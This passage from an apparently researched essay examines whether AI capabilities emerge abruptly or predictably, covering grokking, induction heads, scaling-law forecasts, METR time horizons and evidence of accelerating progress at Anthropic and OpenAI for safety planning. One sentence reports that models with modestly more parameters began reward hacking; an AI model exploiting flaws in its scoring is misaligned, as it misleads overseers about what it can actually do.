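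However, they found a sharp bend in the curve rather than a jump. Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so regular testing would have caught the start of the climb. They also used continuous marking only on the exams, so all-or-nothing marking could still explain the flat stretch on the word problems. The loss threshold may also be less firm than it looks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes abilities as arriving randomly as well as abruptly while loss falls smoothly. If so, two models with the same loss won't always have the same abilities.

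### OpenAI's list of abilities by loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki applied a similar idea to some of the most capable models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* matches levels of log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code with the abilities that appeared at each level. The middle column gives the geometric mean probability of the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Abilities |
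|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A run of solved open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" |

(These values have nothing to do with Du's 2.2, which comes from different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens.)

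The mathematical results are the most striking entry. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, so the date it started testing doesn't fully explain the change. But a problem counts as either solved or unsolved, with no partial credit, and the post doesn't report whether earlier models' failed attempts had been getting closer.

A small fall from 0.80 to 0.76 compounds over many tokens, making a typical passage of 100 tokens e^(100 × 0.04), or about 55, times as probable. This can't predict mathematical success, because a model doesn't have to reproduce a proof word for word. Still, a small improvement at every step could plausibly take long arguments from almost always failing to often working. OpenAI's experience is therefore compatible with Schaeffer's explanation, even though the change in what the models could do was real and important.

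It is much less certain that particular loss levels bring particular abilities. Pachocki identified the levels afterwards, and Yudkowsky, in a comment that thezvi quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. The list has so few entries, and its descriptions are so loose ("fluent conversation", for example), that release dates would fit the abilities about as well as loss levels do.

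Pretraining also wasn't the only thing that changed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan notes that this forecast leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Epoch AI found that heavier reinforcement learning, step-by-step reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. Together, they brought most of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

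Pachocki's answer is that pretraining creates latent abilities and later training draws them out. For example, GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to build reasoning models. But an ability nobody has seen might be either absent or latent. A fair test would give base models at 0.91, 0.82 and 0.76 the same later training and compare the results, but the post reports no such test. Microsoft may provide a partial check. It has measured one of its own base models at 0.819 on OpenAI's data, using the same tokens, according to thezvi. If Microsoft's next model falls below 0.80 and gains similar abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, the case for the levels will be stronger.

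According to the post, the measure is hard to compare across developers because they use different data, and predicting text isn't itself a task that anyone cares about. Google DeepMind researchers have also said that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The most troublesome limit for forecasting is that the minimum possible loss is unknown. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as loss approaches that minimum. If so, the gaps between past levels would be a poor guide to the next one.

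His forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 was at least made in advance, and the wait may be short. At the recent pace estimated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. But the forecast doesn't specify an ability, so almost any impressive result would confirm it. Pachocki says that OpenAI may not even be testing for the abilities that would appear.

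### How much warning can tests give?

Schaeffer and colleagues have established that a reported jump means little until someone has re-marked the same answers with partial credit, on a large enough test. Partial credit can also give practical warning. In a computer break-in with 20 known steps, for example, a tester who marks every step will see that a model gets 80% of steps right when it still completes only 1% of its attempts. If errors halve every year, the tester has two years' notice before the model completes 36% of attempts. If they halve every three months, the tester has six months. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends other checks, such as separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts and looking inside the model for measures that change before the score does.

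Their critics have shown that this won't always work. On Du's two exams, partial credit would have given no warning. The loss would have given some, but only to someone who already knew that 2.2 was the important level.

Christiano's expectation of gradual, visible progress therefore holds up best for abilities that people can break into steps and are already measuring, and Yudkowsky's warning for abilities that nobody knows how to break down or has thought to test. A funder can reasonably wait for evidence about the first group if it would arrive early enough to build a defence, but waiting for a test score to change is risky for the second.

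## Why are some skills learned abruptly, and can that be predicted?

When test scores give no warning, researchers can look inside the model. They have analyzed a few small networks in enough detail to watch a skill form. In several of these networks, the skill developed gradually even though the scores changed suddenly.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and, much later, learns the general rule behind them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They repeatedly showed each network the same 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy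 on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers then worked out how the finished network did it. It turned the numbers a and b into angles, combined them using trigonometry, and picked the answer c that made cos(w(a + b − c)) largest. Since w is a multiple of 2π/113, that c is the correct sum. The network used five values of w, or frequencies. Knowing this, the researchers could measure how well earlier versions of the network did with only those five frequencies, or without them.

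These measures changed long before the test scores did. The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes. It built the general method between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its score on unseen sums stayed almost the same. That score jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, drove this loss because the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

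The network therefore made hidden progress for about 8,000 passes, but nobody could have used it as a warning the first time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive measures of such progress from the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier versions of the network. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

Large language models see most of their training text only about once, so they may learn differently. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar hidden build-up in single-pass training, without the memorisation stage. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it didn't grok everything at once. It improved on different groups of questions at different times, usually well after its loss on related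 training text had levelled off. This is better evidence that learning is delayed than that it is sudden, because they had sorted the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and any group sorted that way will show a sharp rise at that point.

### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change in language models is the formation of induction heads. These are parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". If the text says "Mrs Potter" instead, the model does worse than it did before the heads formed. The mechanism needs two components in different layers. One records which word came before each word, and the other uses that record to find the match.

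*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Before it, they assigned the 500th token of a passage at most 16% more probability, on average, than the 50th. Afterwards the difference was about 49%, regardless of model size. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

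One-layer models made this change only after the researchers altered their design so that a single layer was enough. In small models, removing the induction heads also removed much of the ability to learn from earlier text. This is strong evidence of cause and effect in small models. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the two changes happened together, sometimes based on only 15 snapshots.

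The timing follows some rules. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve

Most skills affect too little text for learning one of them to cause a visible drop in a model's overall loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns many separate skills, each of them abruptly, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the k-th most common skill matters for a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1). Once a model has learned the first n skills, the shares for the remaining skills add up to an amount roughly proportional to n^−α. The loss from those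 unlearned skills therefore falls smoothly as n grows, even though the model learns each skill abruptly.

They tested the idea by training networks on 500 puzzles. In each, the network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones add up to an odd or even number. Some puzzles appeared much more often than others, with the frequencies set by α = 0.4. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but their average loss across all the puzzles fell smoothly.

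In this experiment, the 100th most common puzzle makes up about one example in 1,800, so a network that goes from guessing to perfect on it lowers its average loss by only about 0.05% of the starting value. If training text rarely calls for a dangerous skill, a model could likewise learn it abruptly without visibly changing the loss curve.

Skills are harder to separate in real text than in the puzzles. Michaud and colleagues found that language models usually got better at predicting a given token at several model sizes, perhaps because most tokens draw on several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate those skills by tracking how each example's loss changed as the model's weights moved in particular directions. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, they could tell from ordinary loss curves only which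 digit position an example tested. With the new method, they could also identify the skill of carrying a digit, and they found hidden breakthroughs in a model trained on English.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) repeated the puzzle experiment with 64 tasks. The fall in average loss lasted 22.6 times as long as the fall on the median task. They also argue that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the model already knows, divided by how often the model needs it. If so, a skill that has long been out of reach can become quick to learn once the model has a missing prerequisite, and slow progress until then would be a poor guide to later progress.

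Researchers still disagree about how quickly models learn successive skills. In Michaud's model, rarer skills take longer, so with α = 0.4, learning ten times as many skills takes 25 times as many training steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model in which skills are learned one after another at a steady rate, so ten times as many skills take ten times as many steps. It does not claim that this fully describes real models.

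### The same recipe can give different results

Developers rarely train a large model twice, so they seldom find out how much of an abrupt gain was luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that did well and one that mostly failed.

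As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained only one model of each size could still see a sudden jump at the first size where a run succeeded. Runs still fell into two groups, successes and failures, when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the split. No model below a certain size succeeded, but that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

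They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters, after replacing its final layers with random weights and retraining it 80 times. The skill was modest, though, as the failed versions mostly couldn't give a multiple-choice answer in the right format.

Finding that one model lacks a dangerous skill is weaker evidence than it seems that the next model of the same size will lack it too. If 30% of training runs at that size produce the skill, there is a 17% chance that five runs will all fail to produce it.

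In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether it is possible to predict when an ability will appear in a single training run. In 30 small transformers with identical settings, the ability to copy repeated sequences appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. Howe tracked a component that records the previous word, which formed a median of 975 steps before the copying ability. Forecast windows 300 steps wide contained the step at which copying appeared in all 15 runs held back for testing. The training loss ranked the runs by timing equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead.

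The warning sign could also give false alarms. Howe designed an artificial language in which recording the previous word was useful for reasons other than copying, and the sign appeared in all ten models that could not learn to copy. There were no such false alarms when the test required an early change in behaviour as well as the sign. The fixed 975-step rule also failed when the training settings changed, but across 80 runs the sign appeared about 84% of the way to the point where the ability emerged.

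This is careful work by one researcher on one well-understood skill. If the 84% rule held for a large model trained over 100 days, it would give about nine days' notice of an ability due on day 60. It would give four to eight hours' notice of induction heads, which form in the first 1–2% of a large model's training. That might be enough to pause a training run, but building a new defence requires forecasts for later models, not just the current one.

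### Forecasting the score on a known test

Developers can predict pretraining loss well, but test scores are harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the problem to the probability that models give to wrong options in multiple-choice tests. Suppose that, out of all possible continuations, a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer but now picks the wrong one.

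The researchers measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. About 90% of the questions on a science test had a correlation above 0.75 when performance was measured only by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Only about 40% did when that probability was compared with those of the other options. Brier scores, which give partial credit, did not help because they also depend on the wrong options.

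Averaging over a whole test removes much of this noise. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, Apple, December 2025) predicted scores directly from compute with the formula −ln Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing), C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each test. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, accuracy of 40% rises to 63% after the first increase and 80% after the second. The paper fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives errors for five of the 12 tests.

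| Test | Subject | Average error, percentage points | Error relative to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| Average of all 12 | | 2.0 | 4.7% |

These are good forecasts, but the researchers trained every model with much the same recipe and left out of the fit any run that scored within five points of guessing. The formula therefore can't predict when a model that is still guessing will start to do better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which re-examined data from two earlier projects, found that more often than not a test had no predictable trend, and that a trend in one setting might not hold in another. A developer with a stable recipe can probably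 forecast about as well as Apple did, but an outsider comparing models from several companies should expect to do worse.

For tests on which every current model is guessing, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) suggests training small models on the task itself. This extra training, or fine-tuning, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and the more examples they train on, the earlier it appears. By varying the number of examples, the researchers estimated the loss at which a model would have the ability without fine-tuning. On four tests their estimates came within 0.1 of the true loss, and in some cases they needed only a quarter of the compute at which the ability normally appears.

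An error of 0.1 may not be small. On OpenAI's own code, which is a different measure, 0.1 is nearly the whole gap between GPT-4 and the level at which Pachocki reports new abilities in cybersecurity. All four abilities had already appeared in larger models, so the researchers could check their answers but were not forecasting anything unknown. If a developer quadrupled its compute every year, Snell's method would give a year's notice at best, and a forecast reaching 6.7 times ahead in compute would give about 16 months.

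Compute only partly determines what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of compute. At 10^24 calculations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a test of hard mathematics. They then checked their estimates against models released in the following three months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models scoring below the estimate stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

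That figure counts models and doesn't measure how far off a score might be. The average error across all six tests was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a line that ignored compute, so compute improved the estimates only modestly. The check also covered only levels of compute that the earlier models had already reached. In mathematics the line kept rising, so an estimate of the score achievable with a given compute budget soon became too low. A safety planner who relied on it would have underestimated progress in one of the fields where AI has since advanced most.

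### Abilities nobody has thought to test

All of these forecasts start from a set of questions with known answers. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that there is no theory of which tasks a model will manage simply by getting larger and which require a different kind of internal structure. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that loss thresholds could fill this gap, but researchers can find a threshold only for an ability that somebody has already measured.

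The method of Kangaslahti and colleagues partly solves this problem, because it groups examples that improve together without anyone having to name the skill first. A safety team could look through the groups for anything alarming. The team would still have to recognise which skill a group reflects, and would find only skills that the chosen examples exercise.

Unwanted behaviour can also appear after a small increase in model size. Nanda and colleagues cite experiments in which models with as little as 30% more parameters began reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A method that can predict behaviour at four times the current compute has more than enough range to cover such a change, but only if somebody has already written a test for that behaviour.

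## Has frontier AI progress jumped or sped up since 2024?

Researchers can watch a small network learn step by step, but outsiders studying frontier models, the most capable commercial models, mostly have a few dozen test scores and release dates. These show fairly clearly that progress sped up in 2024. It is harder to tell whether it sped up again in late 2025 or 2026, because the best evidence is data that Anthropic and OpenAI collect about themselves.

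### The acceleration of 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the WeirdML coding test. The researchers fitted each curve to only the early data and checked how well it predicted the results of models from the next six months. Then they added one more data point and repeated the process. A curve that follows chance variation in old scores does badly on this kind of test.

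On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, so progress both jumped and sped up. Grace noticed the same combination in older technologies.

Several other upward-bending curves did almost as well, so we cannot tell from the data how fast progress is now. Epoch AI also had the benefit of hindsight when it assigned models to the pair of lines in 2026. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known which models belonged on which line.

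WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer, so they are weak evidence about progress in other areas.

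The date of the change is oddly early. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best ECI score rose by 90% in April 2024, and that the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40% that October. But OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out only later in 2024. A jump could explain the mismatch, because fitting a bent line with no gap can make a sudden change look like an earlier and gentler one. Suppose scores rose by 8 points a year until December 2024, jumped by 5 points, and then rose by 15 points a year. The fitted line will tend to bend where the two trends cross, more than eight months before the jump.

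### Time horizons and their margins

For years, METR's standard figure was that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate.

Part of the measured speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval from 129 to 211. When METR (2026) revised the tasks in January 2026, the estimate for the same period fell to 131 days, while the estimate for the whole history stayed at about 196. The revision made recent progress look about a quarter faster. The two recent estimates are statistically compatible, and both are shorter than the long-run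 figure, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size is much less certain.

A single model's time horizon gives very little evidence about whether progress has jumped. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling, so a jump worth a year of progress could go undetected. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate its limit. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

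*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how easily a single result can sway an expert. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6's result, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. By November, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, close to her original number. METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the Opus 4.6 result was evidently a poor reason to expect much faster progress that year than she had forecast.

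The new tasks also have answers that a tester can check. Models did worse on other tasks METR tried that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

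### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. Its hacking skills caused most of the alarm, but its scores for general capability also looked like a jump.

Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI. Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February, and Mythos scored about 161 two months later. At Anthropic's earlier rate of about 16 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months, so Mythos was about four months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts measured discontinuities for ships and bombs the same way, but its study counted only those of at least ten years.

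Anthropic estimates that progress became 1.9 times as fast if the new trend starts with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it starts with Opus 4.6. The higher figure is based on little more than the gap between two models.

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's public index. He guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding tests. But a reader said the outside estimates were only conversions of Anthropic's own scores, made to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If that is right, the two results don't conflict, because Mythos was well ahead of Anthropic's previous models but about level with the industry trend, which Anthropic had been lagging.

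There is decent evidence for a larger training run too. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, returned to Anthropic's earlier trend, as expected if much of the gain came from size. A company can't make its models five times as large every few months, so a gain of this kind brings forward progress that would otherwise have come later.

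Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said that AI had not helped significantly. Todd also doubted that AI was the cause. He cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. On the evidence available that spring, Mythos was a jump of a few months for Anthropic but hardly a jump for the field as a whole.

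### What METR found inside Anthropic

The evidence changed in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal test scores, training data and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Its main measurement was the AECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

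That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested this figure might be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

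Three unreleased models provide the strongest evidence that progress sped up rather than jumped once. Anthropic finished training them, under the codenames Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, which would add about 8 points over the next six months. The faster rate, about 29 points a year, would add more than 14. The unreleased models fit the faster rate, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, according to thezvi. An outsider relying on public releases would have seen the change months late.

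But these models don't rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. A commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well (dprkay 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). The start date of METR's faster period supports this reading. Mythos was about 5 points above the old trend in April 2026. If progress then continued at 1.63 times the old rate, the new line, extended backwards, would cross the old one about six and a half months earlier, around the start of October 2025, which is when METR's faster period begins. The agreement could be a coincidence, but it means that a fit with a bend in October is poor evidence that anything changed then.

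The cause of the speed-up is even less certain than its shape. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

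Employees' own estimates give a rough check. Staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. In the spring, when they reported a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If the pace grows as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain doubles it, then a 12-fold gain makes progress 1.6 times as fast, which is close to METR's figure. But people tend to overrate how much AI helps them, and if the true gain is fourfold, progress is only 1.3 times as fast.

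Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, a rival explanation that doesn't require help from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, then sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025. Growth in the industry's best score did not speed up twice.

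This is a serious challenge to the 80% figure. Rodriguez says a research breakthrough might have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. But OpenAI's 2024 speed-up lasted too, with roughly straight lines before and after the change. The test is whether Anthropic's line keeps getting steeper, because reasoning training should raise the rate of progress once, while AI that improves AI research should keep raising it as the models get better. A handful of models over a few months is too little data to tell whether the line is still getting steeper.

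METR may have better evidence than it could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR says much of it was open to several interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That fear is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the most important number, the size of the speedup.

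Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some internal disagreements. The uncertainty also affects the safety measures that Anthropic has tied to the speed of its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Months later, two groups of experts with inside access still could not settle whether the models had crossed it.

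### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a much sharper bend, at a different date. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines to the losses OpenAI published in November 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

The 2024 acceleration involved little change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had an ECI score of 127 and o3 had 149.

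The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the bend may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi, who reports this concern, doubts that it is right, though he notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text. Another possible source of error is that GPT-4o changed how the models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress. If it raised the loss by 3%, the true rate before 2026 would have been about 0.029 a year, and the speed-up would be about fivefold instead of sevenfold, which leaves most of the bend in place. The change also can't explain the fall since February if OpenAI has split text the same way since GPT-4o.

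The small sample is probably a lesser problem, because every model reads the same text and an unrepresentative sample would affect them all. I worry more that a change in training data could distort the measure, since the text is OpenAI's own code.

If OpenAI has been training its models on more code similar to this text, their loss on it would fall faster than their general ability rose. Losses on several other kinds of text would show whether that happened. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but the two companies' numbers can't be compared directly.

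If the bend is real, it may still be a catch-up after a slow period. Another LessWrong commenter, in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model codenamed Spud, which appeared around March 2026. A few larger training runs followed. On this account, the slow period was as unusual as the fast one. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year, so the recent pace is only about three times the long-run average.

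OpenAI gives a similar explanation. It credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The company knows more about this than anyone else, and its account gives little reason to expect the sevenfold rate to last, because a backlog of old ideas can be used only once. But AI's contribution could grow as the backlog runs out, which might keep the rate high.

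### Do benchmarks overstate progress on real work?

All of these measures come from tests or text prediction. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that they give a badly misleading picture of real work. He compared them with OpenAI and Google data on tasks their own staff give to AI. He used the task length that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The time horizons implied by the models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on September 1, extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

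Some gap between benchmark results and real-world ability is to be expected. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and ordinary jobs: a computer can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. But Naam also makes the stronger claim that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

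OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's agents had on the shorter ones, so at these modest success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

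A rough calculation extends this to other success rates. It uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and assumes that the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time task length doubles.

| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 hours | 8 hours | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
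| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The bottom row lies far outside the data and could easily be wrong, but its 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. If the table is roughly right, Naam has found a real effect of reliability but generalised it too far. At 80% success, progress on OpenAI's own work has been slow. At 50%, the task length doubles every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, and at 30% it keeps pace with METR's. The benchmark greatly overstates how long a task an AI can do at work, but it is a fairly good guide to how fast that length is growing, except where people need the AI to be right nearly every time.

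The 80% standard may also hide progress. Some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, perhaps because it lacks access to a system or the task was impossible. If that happens to 15% of tasks, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Researchers probably also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

Results also differ widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. The average success rate can therefore change just because the mix of tasks changed.

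The row of the table that matters to a user depends on how serious a failure would be. Someone who can easily check a result and try again, as with a mathematical proof, gets most of the benefit at a 30% success rate. A company that wants to leave an AI in charge of something expensive has to wait for 80% or more. The same model can seem to be improving very quickly to one user and barely at all to another.

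### Which shape fits each measure

| Measure | Best-fitting shape | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, whole industry | A jump and an acceleration in 2024 | Mostly programming and mathematics |
| METR's time horizon | Acceleration | Changing tasks and wide intervals |
| WeirdML | Steady growth | Little data from before reasoning models |
| Anthropic's own index | A jump of a few months at Mythos, then a moderate acceleration | Few models, and most of the key evidence redacted |
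| OpenAI's pretraining loss | A sharp acceleration in 2026, perhaps temporary | Possible catch-up after two slow years |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | Fast growth at 30–50% success, slow at 80% | Too few dates to show a shape |

None of these measures shows a jump of even one year since 2024, although METR's margins of error are wide enough to hide one. The accelerations have mattered more for planning safety work. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is two years away at the current rate. A jump the size of Mythos's would bring it four months closer, while a lasting doubling of the rate would bring it a year closer. A defence that takes 18 months to build would be ready in time after the jump, but not after the doubling.

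## Could AI research done by AI become self-sustaining?

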